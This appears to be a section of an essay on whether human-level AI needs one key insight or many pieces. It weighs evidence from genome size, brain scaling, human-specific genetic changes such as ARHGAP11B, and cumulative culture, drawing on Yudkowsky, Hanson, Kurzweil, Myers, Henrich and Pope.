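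In 2013 Yudkowsky placed AI on a scale that runs from a rock through a bacterium, a spider, a lizard, a mouse and a chimpanzee to a human. He thought it was still below the mouse but moving up steadily. Large language models don't fit well on that scale, because they learned to write essays and computer programs from text that people had produced, without first learning to climb trees or find food like an ape. Yudkowsky did consider that engineers might match the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, but he expected that this success might not carry over to abilities unique to humans. If AI develops in a different order from animals, the length of each stage in evolution is a poor guide to how many insights are still missing.

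## Genome size and the comparison with software

The genome indicates how complicated a brain is more directly than the dates of evolution do. It contains the instructions for growing a human brain, so its length puts a rough upper limit on *K*(human), the description length of a human brain before it has learned anything. Both sides of the dispute have compared brains with computer programs and drawn opposite conclusions.

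Yudkowsky made the comparison in his 2011 debate with Hanson. According to the transcript they published, he said that people have about 30,000 genes and 750 megabytes of DNA, at least 90 percent of it junk. He therefore called the brain "simply not a very complicated artifact" compared with Windows Vista, Microsoft's 2007 operating system. He found it shocking that something so simple could be so powerful and so hard to understand, and he thought the brain probably used design principles that Microsoft didn't know.

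He infers from the genome that the brain's design is short, and from the brain's abilities that this design must rest on powerful principles. Neither inference shows how many principles there are. Yudkowsky did guess that researchers needed about ten more insights, definitely not one or a thousand and probably not a hundred, but he based this on his reading in cognitive science. He took Judea Pearl's work on probability and causality as an example of an insight, and asked how many more of that size would fill the gaps in a large encyclopedia of the field. He admitted that this was hard to quantify. Ten is just below Bach's range of 12 to 200.

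### How much information the genome contains

One copy of the human genome has 3.1 billion letters, which come to 775 megabytes at two bits each. *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Malmesbury, starts from twice that figure because most cells have two copies, one from each parent. But the copies differ in only about one letter in a thousand, so the second adds very little to the design.

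Most of the 775 megabytes probably don't matter either. Biologists estimate the size of the functional genome, the part whose sequence affects the organism, by comparing human DNA with that of other mammals. Mutations accumulate freely in sequences that do nothing, but natural selection removes many of the mutations in functional sequences, so those change more slowly. Such comparisons suggest that selection preserves 8 to 11 percent of the human genome, or 62 to 85 megabytes. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a person, which would be hard to explain if most DNA did something important.

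Even the functional part of the genome contains less information than its length suggests. Cells read genes in three-letter words. There are 64 possible words, so each could carry 6 bits, but they specify only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a stop signal. Choosing among these 21 options takes about 4.4 bits.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reached a smaller figure by a different method. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he removed the repeated sequences from the genome and was left with 23 million bytes, which he noted was less than Microsoft Word. By 2010 his estimate was about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and converted it into a million lines of code, according to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. Writing that much code at ten finished lines a day would take 400 person-years.

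Lossless compression, which allows the whole genome to be recovered, can't reduce it to 50 million bytes as Kurzweil claimed. His example of a repeated sequence, Alu, is about 300 letters long and has over a million copies in the genome. Those copies have mutated separately for millions of years, so a lossless version has to record how each one differs. Programs designed to compress DNA shorten a human genome by only about a fifth. To get down to 50 million bytes, Kurzweil would have to discard sequence judged to have no function. His result would then be close to the estimates based on selection, so the mistake affects his reasoning more than his answer.

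| Item | Size in megabytes |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Word | 2,100 |
| Human genome, both copies | 1,550 |
| Human genome, one copy | 775 |
| The 8 to 11 percent that selection preserves | 62 to 85 |
| Kurzweil's 2010 estimate for the whole genome | 50 |
| Kurzweil's 2010 estimate for the brain | 25 |
| Genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* | 1.25 |

Even the smallest figure for the human genome, 25 megabytes, leaves room for many ideas. That much plain text would fill about 25 thick books, and a textbook can explain backpropagation in a few pages. The genome's size is evidence against a design as large as Windows Vista, but length alone can't show how many ideas the design contains. The same is true of the genetic changes since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

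### What development adds

P. Z. Myers, a developmental biologist, attacked Kurzweil's calculation twice in August 2010. He first argued that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and rules for when cells use them, not the brain's design, and that the brain takes shape as cells respond to one another. Biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) added that one can't infer a limit on the complexity of a process from the amount of information in the seed that starts it. He compared this to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) also rejected Kurzweil's inference and said that he misunderstood how the brain develops.

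Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He was only claiming that the genome limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. In terms of description length, the claim is roughly this:

*K*(newborn brain) ≤ *K*(genome) + *K*(what reads the genome) + *K*(chance events) + a small constant

The cell interactions Myers describes belong to the second and third terms, so the dispute depends on how large those terms are and whether they contain any of the design.

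Several readers of Malmesbury's essay thought that the machinery for reading the genome might be very complicated. They pointed out that a program's length depends on its language and that only a living cell can read DNA, so a comparison with Word means little until somebody translates one into the other's language. But bacteria suggest that the machinery doesn't need a long description, because the 1.25 megabytes of *E. coli* DNA include instructions for making the molecules that copy and read that DNA. A human egg and womb are more elaborate, but the human genome contains the instructions for making them too. Each cell also inherits some physical structure directly from its parent cell, and biologists still debate how much information this adds.

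Chance events add far more information. Identical twins have the same genome but differently wired brains, and Myers notes that each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, is unique. A brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Recording which neuron each connection leads to would take about 36 bits per connection, or 450 terabytes in total, more than five million times the size of the functional genome.

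Hardly any of that detail is design, because many other arrangements would have worked equally well. One of Malmesbury's readers explains this with the game *Minecraft*, which generates an intricate landscape from a single number called a seed. The program creates plenty of detail, but a player who wants a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify would have to try roughly 2 to the power 100 seeds to find it. The same reader gives an example from the brain. When people are malnourished, a connection between two specific groups of neurons makes the body burn less energy to keep warm. Chemistry alone doesn't make that connection more likely than thousands of useless ones, so some part of the DNA has to specify it.

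Kurzweil is therefore probably right that the genome limits the design of a newborn's brain, but Myers is right that any particular brain contains far more information. Myers also has the stronger argument about lines of code. Kurzweil's 25 megabytes are instructions for cells, and a computer could follow them only by simulating the chemistry of a growing embryo, which no computer can do. To avoid that simulation, a programmer would have to write a different kind of program, based on an understanding of how the brain works, and it would not necessarily be as short.

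### Would a smaller Windows need deeper ideas?

Even if the brain's design is short, it may not rest on powerful principles. Hallquist (2012), in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, disputes Yudkowsky's argument that it does. He worked from his own transcript of the debate, in which Yudkowsky seems to say that the brain probably involves a thousand deep mathematical insights. The published transcript has "can't say" where Hallquist heard "can say", and the published wording fits Yudkowsky's guess of ten. But Hallquist's objection applies whatever the number is.

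Hallquist imagined Microsoft telling its engineers to make Windows much more compressible while keeping most of what it does. They recycle code and make each piece do as many jobs as possible. Many of their tricks work only in this system and would not help in building a much more powerful one. The engineers end up with a smaller Windows, but they haven't discovered anything deep about operating systems. Evolution may have produced a compact genome in the same way. For example, cells can join the parts of one gene in several ways to make several proteins, and a single protein can do different jobs in different tissues.

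Programmers tell a story about an extreme case of such tricks. Around 1960, Mel Kaye wrote a blackjack program for a computer with very little memory. The computer stored every instruction as a number, so when Kaye needed a number for a calculation, he looked for an instruction with the same value to reuse. This saved space but gave no insight into blackjack, and it made the program extremely hard for anyone else to change.

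Evolution has a reason to keep designs short that has nothing to do with insight. Malmesbury illustrates it with an imaginary social network where nobody can write new posts, and users can only copy existing ones imperfectly. If people copy a post of *L* characters *T* times, and each character has a probability *μ* of changing, the expected number of perfect copies is *T*(1 − *μ*)^*L*. If this is below one, the original tends to disappear. The longest post that can last is therefore:

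*L* = ln *T* / −ln(1 − *μ*)

If each post is copied ten times with a 1 percent chance of error per character, the limit is about 229 characters. A 280-character post leaves only 0.6 perfect copies on average and gradually turns to nonsense, while a 200-character post leaves 1.3 and can survive. Genomes face a similar limit, although it applies only to the functional part, and sexual reproduction loosens it. The brain's instructions would therefore have to be fairly short, whether they contained deep principles or thousands of space-saving tricks.

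Malmesbury's favourite natural mechanism shows how odd these tricks can be. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* needs oxygen. An engineer designing a robot of that size might give it oxygen sensors, propellers and a circuit that compares the readings from opposite sides. The bacteria manage without any of these. Each cell twists as it grows, and starving cells form long chains that tangle together in a clump. The ends of a chain can't turn, so the twisting makes it buckle outwards like a tentacle. Cells with more oxygen grow faster, so most of the tentacles form on the side where oxygen is plentiful, and the clump spreads in that direction. The solution is beautifully simple, but understanding it completely would teach someone little about how to make a robot find its way through a city.

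Some of Hallquist's readers replied that compression and insight are much the same thing. On the description-length view, understanding something means finding a short program that produces it, so engineers who greatly shortened Windows would by definition have learned something deep about it. One reader cited a real attempt at this kind of compression, led by the computer scientist Alan Kay. The project aimed to provide personal computing, including equivalents of Windows, Office, a browser and an email program, in about 20,000 lines of code. At 50 lines a page, that is 400 pages, or one book.

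According to the same reader, the shorter code also made the system more flexible. A single graphics program drew everything from letters to windows, so a programmer could make windows rotate by adding two lines of code. Adding a programming language took one or two hundred lines. The disadvantage was that the system ran more slowly, which the reader admitted to having glossed over.

Kay's project and Mel Kaye's blackjack program are both short, but only Kay's made the next addition easier. A better test of insight than length may be whether someone who understands the short version can use it to build things its designer never planned. The brain partly passes this test, since people learn chess and calculus with a design that evolved before either existed, but that shows only that some of the design is general. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, says in an interview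 with Web of Stories that biology may have underlying principles but that its results are often "very, very gadgety". He compares it to a car, which has an engine based on a relatively simple idea but now also has electronic devices to adjust the spark and raise the windows. If the brain is like that, Yudkowsky could be right about its basic design even if most of the genome's instructions for the brain are for gadgets.

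### Four things that people call redundancy

People on both sides call the genome and the brain redundant, but they use the word in several senses, which have different implications for how many ideas human-level intelligence requires.

A hundred copies of a page contain little more information than one copy and an instruction to repeat it. Kurzweil relies on this when he says that the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, consists of a module of four types of neuron repeated about ten billion times. Each kidney also has about a million copies of the same filter. Because a brain can repeat the same design many times, an engineer can infer very little from the number of neurons about how many insights she needs. Myers objects that a cortex of perfectly identical modules wouldn't work, but a program can make its modules differ at random with one extra line. It needs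 more only if the modules have to differ in specific ways.

Redundancy can also mean sequence that has no function. Excluding it leaves biologists less to explain, but the rest could still contain one idea or thousands. It is also easy to exclude too much, because some DNA that doesn't code for proteins controls when cells turn genes on and off, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) explains. One of Hallquist's readers describes a zebrafish experiment in which deleting a piece of non-coding DNA damaged the embryos. The human version prevented the damage, even though the two sequences had almost nothing in common. Comparisons between species could easily miss a function like that. In other cases only the length of a stretch matters, because it keeps two other pieces the right distance apart. A spacer of 1,000 letters takes up 2,000 bits of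 the genome, but specifying its length takes only about 10.

A third meaning is backup. Mice that lack a particular gene sometimes look normal because a related gene performs the same function. Engineers also build in spares, and a second copy of a part requires no new insight beyond the decision to include it. Counting the spares therefore exaggerates how many ideas a design contains. Backups also make it harder to find out what the parts do, because a biologist who removes a gene and sees no change may wrongly conclude that the animal never needed it.

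Finally, different parts may do overlapping work in different ways. People judge distance partly from the slight difference between what their two eyes see, and partly from how quickly nearby things seem to move past as they walk. Someone who loses an eye can still use the second method. The two methods use different geometry, so a full explanation of human vision needs both ideas, but a robot may need only one. This kind of overlap is the most difficult for the many-pieces view, because the brain may contain a thousand ideas even if far fewer would be enough for human-level AI.

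### Thousands of programmers

Supporters of the many-pieces view also compare the brain with software, but they focus on how much work software takes to develop. Tomasik thinks thousands of developers work on Microsoft Office, which he considers far simpler than a mammal's brain, with its many small parts that evolution has finely tuned. He therefore argues that building a brain would take software developers an immense amount of work.

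Malmesbury's claim that a human is simpler than Word alone refers to the instructions for growing a person, while Tomasik is thinking of the finished brain with all its adjustments, so the two don't contradict each other. Neither the size of Word nor the number of people who work on Office shows how complex office software needs to be. Word once came on roughly ten floppy disks, which would hold less than 20 megabytes, and it could already do most of what people want from a word processor. Its current size is an upper limit on its description length, and probably a very loose one.

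Along with Brooks's paper, Tomasik cites Wirth's law, which says that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. He takes it as a reminder of how quickly software grows in complexity, and so as a reason to doubt that a few insights could take an AI all the way to superintelligence. But Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist the law is named after, argued in 1995 that much of this growth was unnecessary, and blamed companies for adding features without considering whether they were essential. To show that software could be much leaner, he and his colleague Jürg Gutknecht had written an operating system and its compiler largely by themselves. Wirth's law is therefore evidence about how companies write software, and it doesn't show that a complicated task always needs a large program.

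Genomes may have grown in a similar way. Nautilus' *Why Our Genome and Technology Are Both Riddled With Crawling Horrors* points out that people who maintain a large system find it easier to make small changes than to start again, so old components remain long after anyone would choose them. If the brain also contains such leftovers, it is more complex than intelligence requires. Still, Tomasik has a point about fine-tuning. Two engineers can write a small operating system because they know exactly what it should do, but nobody has a comparable specification for a mind.

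### A short program with large weights

Operating systems are a poor comparison for the brain in one important way, because programmers write nearly everything in them. A neural network consists of a program that people write and weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. The program adjusts the weights during training, and this is how the network learns most of what it contains.

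Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a very compact example in October 2025. His nanochat has about 8,000 lines of code, or roughly a third of a megabyte, and they cover every stage of making a small chatbot. For about $100 of rented computing, the program trains a model with some 560 million weights. At two bytes each, they take up 1.1 gigabytes, more than 3,000 times as much as the code. The extra information comes mainly from the text that the model reads, about 11 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

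*K*(trained model) ≤ *K*(code) + *K*(training text) + *K*(random starting numbers) + a small constant

Like the genome, nanochat needs something to read it. It relies on PyTorch, a library for building neural networks that is far longer than nanochat itself. But most of PyTorch's code is for speed and other uses. In 2024 Karpathy wrote llm.c, a program that trains the 2019 language model GPT-2 in about 1,000 lines of C, without PyTorch. It is much slower on an ordinary processor, but it shows that the method itself can be described in a short program.

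A short program can still depend on many insights. Nanochat uses backpropagation, attention, a method of splitting text into tokens, and rules for deciding how far to change each weight, among other things. Each takes at most a few hundred lines, but researchers spent decades finding them and discarding alternatives that didn't work. The code also doesn't show how much human-level AI would need, because the $100 model is far less capable than a person. But nanochat does show that the size of a finished mind, or of anything else that learns, is a very poor guide to how much somebody had to design.

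The genome resembles the code much more than the weights. It is millions of times too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for forming them and for changing them with experience. In *My computational framework for the brain*, Byrnes similarly says that the neocortex, the main part of the human cortex, starts out like a network with random weights and can't do anything useful until it has learned from what it senses and does. This also answers Myers's point about the Intel processor. A processor can run a game only after someone has written and installed the game, whereas a baby learns a language by listening to people talk.

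Experience affects even the brain's basic wiring. Hallquist points out that the brain may draw on information from its environment as well as its genes, so a simple genome doesn't imply a simple brain. In experiments in the 1960s, researchers kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first few months. Most cells in its visual cortex stopped responding to that eye, and few recovered after the eye was opened. Nearly every kitten grows up with light in both eyes, so light can guide some of the wiring that the genome would otherwise have to specify. An engineer would also have to provide such information, but could do so by collecting data, which doesn't require a new insight for each fact.

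In his 2011 reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson compared the brain to New York, which is a powerful city because it has so much in it. He said few people would move to a better-designed city built in the desert. He thought a mind is likewise powerful mainly because of its knowledge, routines and strategies. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a particular function. A trained network resembles both in some ways. Nanochat is useless without its training text, as Hanson would expect, but nobody had to design its 560 million weights one by one.

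The comparison with nanochat fails where the genome specifies behaviour directly. Byrnes says that only some of the brain starts out blank, and that the older regions beneath the cortex do not. The connection that saves energy during malnutrition belongs to one of those regions, and the reader who described it estimates that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds or perhaps a few thousand small groups of cells, each with a special role. The functional genome is also about 200 times as long as nanochat's code, though much of it is for building the rest of the body. Engineers can leave out the control of body temperature, but they may need to include curiosity and the desire for company, which influence what a child tries to learn and could depend on similar circuits.

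## What changed between ape and human

Apes have nearly all the same brain regions as people, including those that control hunger and body temperature, so most of the genome's instructions for the brain can't explain why only people write books and build cities. The explanation must be something our ancestors gained after their line split from that of the chimpanzees. Researchers have proposed a bigger brain, particular genetic changes, and culture, meaning the knowledge and habits that people learn from one another. All of these could be partly right. A mutation that created a new mental ability would be a good precedent for the single decisive insight in the silver bullet hypothesis, but a bigger brain might just be more of what apes already have.

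### More neurons of the same kind

In 2005 the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent published a simple way to count neurons. They dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the nuclei of its cells remain, stir the liquid until it is uniform, and count the neurons' nuclei in a few small samples. Human brains turned out to have about 86 billion neurons, not the 100 billion that textbooks usually gave. Here are some of the group's figures, which are partly estimates for the gorilla:

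| Animal | Brain weight in grams | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 76 | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Gorilla | About 500 | About 30 billion | About 9 billion |
| Human | About 1,500 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | About 4,600 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The brain of a capybara, a large rodent, weighs nearly as much as a macaque's but has only a quarter of the neurons, because larger rodent brains have larger neurons. In primates the neurons stay about the same size, so a brain with three times as many neurons weighs about three times as much. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a 2014 paper from Herculano-Houzel's group, reports that the human brain fits every such scaling rule found for primates. It has the expected weight for its number of neurons and the expected ratio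 of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere. Some other primates have a higher ratio.

The human brain has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* suggests that people's superior abilities might simply reflect this difference. But an elephant has three times as many neurons as a person. Nearly all of them are in its cerebellum, so people who favour this explanation usually count only neurons in the cortex, where humans are well ahead of elephants. Whales may be a more serious exception. In 2014 a Danish-led team estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human figure. The comparison isn't decisive, because the team used a different counting method and a whale has no hands and can't light a fire. But it casts doubt on whether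 the number of neurons is enough by itself to explain human abilities.

Growing a larger brain may have needed few genetic changes. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, a 2021 paper, says that human brains grew larger mainly by continuing to grow at the foetal rate into early infancy, and that changes in the activity of a few regulating genes were enough to cause this. Neurons descend from founder cells that multiply by dividing. If every founder cell doubled in each round of division, going from an ape's 30 billion neurons to a human's 86 billion would take about 1.5 extra rounds (log₂(86/30)). The real process was less even, since the cortex grew more than other parts. The paper also says that the brain of the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, differs more from those of early mammals than ours does.

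The main obstacle to a larger brain may have been food. According to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, a gorilla has to eat for about eight hours a day to meet its brain's energy needs. Cooked food yields more calories and is easier to digest, so fire could have made a larger brain possible without any improvement in the brain's design.

### How quickly the brain grew

If one mutation had produced most of the growth in brain size, fossil skulls might show a new species starting with a much larger brain than its ancestor and then changing little. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, looked for this pattern in 285 skulls of hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. They separated changes over time within each species from differences between species, and allowed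 for body size. Many fossils have uncertain ages, body weights and classifications, so they ran 24 versions of the analysis, each on 1,000 sets of plausible values.

Brains grew relative to bodies within individual species, and the number of times a lineage had split didn't help to predict brain size. Growth was slow in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus* and faster in later ones, including our own. Püschel and colleagues think this acceleration fits a feedback loop in which larger brains led to more social life, technology or language, which then favoured larger brains.

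Other researchers think brain size grew less steadily. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped skulls into periods of 100,000 years and found two phases of growth, from 2 million to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each after a long period when brain size was fairly stable. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, a 2023 paper, also finds frequent standstills during the rise from about 350 millilitres in the earliest hominins to a peak average of 1,499 in *Homo sapiens*. It presents these standstills as evidence against the gradual growth within species that Püschel and colleagues describe.

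This disagreement doesn't matter much for the silver bullet hypothesis, because neither account looks like the work of one mutation. Even Gingerich's shorter phase of growth lasted 500,000 years, or about 23,000 generations, whereas a mutation with a 1 percent advantage can spread through a small population in about 1,800 generations. He also found that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, which is about what biologists measure in living populations.

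Skulls show a brain's size but little of its wiring, so a new circuit could have appeared without leaving a trace. Steady growth in brain size could also have had a sudden effect once it crossed a threshold, just as gradual gains in aircraft range eventually made it possible to cross the Atlantic.

### Thousands of candidate mutations

Geneticists have searched for human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other animals over long periods but changed unusually fast in the human line. According to *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease*, these regions average 266 letters in length and have about 1.7 changes per 100 letters that are unique to humans, compared with about 0.2 unique to chimpanzees in the same regions of their DNA.

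The best-known example is HAR1, which is active in the cortex of a human foetus at seven to nine weeks. *Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA* reports that HAR1 has 18 changes since our split from chimpanzees, where 0.27 would be normal. The chimpanzee version differs from a chicken's by only two letters. Strong natural selection could explain the rapid change in humans, but so could a known bias in how cells repair DNA, which replaces an A or a T with a C or a G. All 18 changes are of this kind. Some accelerated regions may therefore have changed quickly without any benefit.

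Geneticists have listed about 3,000 of these regions. With an average length of 266 letters and an average rate of change of 1.7%, the regions contain roughly 14,000 letters that changed in humans. Copying errors alone would have changed about 650 times as many letters in our line, so the list narrows the search a great deal but still contains far too many changes to test together.

Most accelerated regions don't code for proteins. Many seem to control when and where genes are active, and they tend to lie near genes involved in the growth of the cortex. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* noted in 2022 that researchers had not yet determined how these regions changed that growth. In February 2025 Xiekui Cui, Yin Shen and colleagues published a more direct test in *Nature*. They grew neurons from human and chimpanzee stem cells, used a form of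 the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off 20 accelerated regions one at a time, and measured how gene activity changed. They found differences between the species, such as changes in one region that weakened the activity of *NPAS3*, a gene involved in brain development. They also linked a variant in another region to longer outgrowths from human neurons.

These are modest effects on cells in a dish. Debra Silver's group at Duke University found a larger one in 2015, when they gave mouse embryos either the human or the chimpanzee version of an accelerated region called HARE5. The human version produced a cortex about 12 percent larger. If gains of that size multiplied, about ten would triple the size of a cortex. Mice are a poor guide to exact numbers in apes, but the result suggests that a moderate number of helpful changes could have expanded our ancestors' brains to the size of ours.

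### What the complete ape genomes added

Until recently, geneticists had to leave the most repetitive parts of ape DNA out of these comparisons. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues filled nearly all the gaps for six species, including chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025). Between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome does not line up letter for letter with another species' genome, because pieces have multiplied, moved or disappeared. That is far more than Marcus's 1.5 percent, which covers only changes to single letters.

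The new genomes also more than doubled one list of the fastest-changing regions in the human lineage, from 1,581 to 3,268. But the team found 13,128 such regions across four ape lineages, so only a quarter of them are in ours. Humans have about 42 million letters of duplicated DNA found in no other ape, compared with 70 million for gorillas and 100 million for orangutans. So the amount of genetic change doesn't set humans apart, and most of it probably has nothing to do with intelligence. A later paper, *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, refines the list by comparing several people's complete genomes, since a letter that differs between one person and one chimpanzee may also differ between two people.

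A few of the changes look more relevant. Yoo and colleagues single out a fast-changing part of *ADCYAP1*, a gene that is less active in certain motor cortex neurons in humans than in macaques. The gene is also less active in the corresponding neurons of songbirds, which, like humans, learn their sounds from others. Of 19,244 primate genes, the team found only six largely restricted to humans, and at least one of those also occurs in gorillas.

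The team also emphasizes four groups of duplicated genes that earlier experiments had linked to growth of the frontal cortex or other changes specific to humans. It thinks these duplications challenge the idea that apes differ mainly through subtle changes to genetic switches, which is close to what King and Wilson proposed in 1975.

### How much one gene can do

Among these duplicated genes, *ARHGAP11B* comes closest to a genetic silver bullet. It arose about 5 million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. Later, a single C changed to a G, which altered how cells cut and join the gene's instructions and gave its protein a new ending. In 2015 Wieland Huttner's group in Dresden put the gene into mouse embryos. The cells that give rise to the cortex multiplied, and in some embryos the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice, began to fold. Without the C-to-G change, the copy had no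 such effect.

In 2020 the group reported that marmoset foetuses with the human gene developed a larger and more folded cortex. Two years later, researchers tested the gene in organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Adding it to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of an important type of progenitor cell, and blocking it in human organoids reduced that number to the chimpanzee level.

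So changing one letter of DNA can make a large difference to how a cortex grows. But the change works by making existing cells keep multiplying, and it would have done nothing without the duplicated gene and the machinery for building a cortex. As with the mole's eyes, a biologist could understand the mutation without knowing how to build the organ. Neanderthals had the gene too, so it can't explain anything that only *Homo sapiens* did.

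*NOTCH2NL*, another of the duplicated genes, also keeps founder cells dividing for longer. When researchers deleted it from human organoids in 2018, the cells turned into neurons earlier and the organoids were smaller. *SRGAP2C* affects wiring more than size. In mice with this gene, neurons receive more connections from other parts of the cortex, and in a 2021 experiment the mice were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

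All these experiments measure growth, wiring or simple learning. A mental operation like Chomsky's "merge" would not show up in an organoid, and probably not in a mouse, so the results can't rule out a mutation that made a new kind of thought possible. But no one has identified such a mutation. *FOXP2* once seemed a promising candidate, because a fault in it left half the members of a London family with severe speech problems, and its protein differs from the chimpanzee version in only two places. However, Neanderthals had the same version of the protein, and a 2018 study found no sign that natural selection had recently spread a new version of the gene through our species.

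### Knowledge that builds up over generations

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate the planet mainly because they accumulate knowledge over generations. He thinks an individual without that knowledge is not much more intelligent than an ape.

One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in central Australia in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, which they knew how to prepare safely. The explorers copied only part of the method. They grew weaker despite having plenty of nardoo to eat, and both died. They were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha but lacked knowledge that no one could have worked out in a few weeks.

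Henrich also cites a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantities and causes. On social tests, such as copying a solution they had just been shown, the children got 74 percent right and the apes only about a third. This is good evidence that people have a special talent for learning from others at an early age, but weaker evidence that they have no other advantage, since others could appear as a child's brain develops over the following years. The demonstrators were also human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage.

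A small improvement in copying could have had a large effect, even without any new principle of thought. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill reaches 1/(1 − *p*) people on average before somebody gets it wrong. That is 10 people if *p* is 90 percent, 20 if it is 95 percent and 100 if it is 99 percent. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses the first two figures to argue that culture could suddenly become much more useful as a species' other abilities improve.

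Henrich also tries to explain why other animals didn't do the same. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so it is an advantage only if there is a lot worth learning, but there is little to learn until animals with large brains have built up some knowledge. He suggests that several things helped our ancestors past this obstacle: life on the ground freed their hands for tools, predators forced them into larger groups, and lasting bonds between parents gave children more relatives to learn from. He admits that this part is speculative. If he is right, the change had several causes, most of them unrelated to how brains compute.

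### Two reasons to set the comparison aside

Christiano and the AI researcher Quintin Pope both use culture to argue that we can learn little about AI from the human case, but for different reasons. Christiano, whom *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, argues that natural selection wasn't optimizing chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture. It doesn't favor traits because they will help distant descendants, and an individual gains little by passing on what it knows. So there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things but brought them no immediate benefit. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so he expects them to find such changes earlier and usefulness to rise more smoothly.

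This argument concedes to supporters of the silver bullet hypothesis that a simple change might turn an ape-like mind into a far more capable one. A reply to the essay, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, says that such changes must have existed, because humans could hardly have evolved without them. The main disagreement is about whether researchers would overlook them for long.

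*Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that AI researchers might overlook simple but powerful changes to their systems. It says people probably wouldn't have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from culture before seeing an example, and that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version of them. It gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. The essay acknowledges that these are guesses, but they are useful because they separate whether simple changes can bring large gains from whether people will pursue all such changes, two questions that are often treated as one.

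Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, puts more weight on how information passes between generations. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI systems suddenly become much more capable. In most animals, he says, nearly everything a brain learns is lost when the animal dies, and only genes carry information forward. Human culture preserves some of what people learn. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

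The exact figure means little, because it assumes that an adjustment in one brain adds as much as a generation of natural selection. But learning is so much faster than evolution that the general point would hold even if the figure were far off. Pope concludes that humans pulled ahead because they got around a bottleneck, not because of a small change to the design of the brain. AI developers don't have this bottleneck, since they use most of their computing power to train large models and don't discard everything those models learn each time they make a tiny change to the design. Pope therefore doesn't expect a similar jump in AI, though he thinks progress could still become very fast if AI systems contribute to AI research or look for new training data themselves.

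*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that AI systems helping to build better AI systems would be a lot like people teaching people. It also argues that the human case must count as some evidence, because we would expect a different future for AI if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress to appear. Both are reasonable points about the speed of change, but they don't show that the change would come from a single idea.

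### Why only one species did it

Pope's account doesn't explain why our ancestors got past the bottleneck and other apes didn't. Access to human culture isn't enough. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son Donald. After nine months she responded to dozens of spoken phrases but had not learned to say a word, while Donald had started to imitate her calls. An ape's throat and mouth are poorly suited to speech, but apes that learned hand signs in later experiments didn't master grammar or teach themselves mathematics. So some difference in the brain must matter, even if culture accounts for most of what adults can do.

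Other animals do pass on some of what they learn. Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast were cracking nuts with stones at least 4,300 years ago. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that none of 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia had solved a three-step puzzle in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each group, 14 learned to solve it. So apes can learn things from one another that they would be unlikely to discover alone, and the human advantage may be one of degree.

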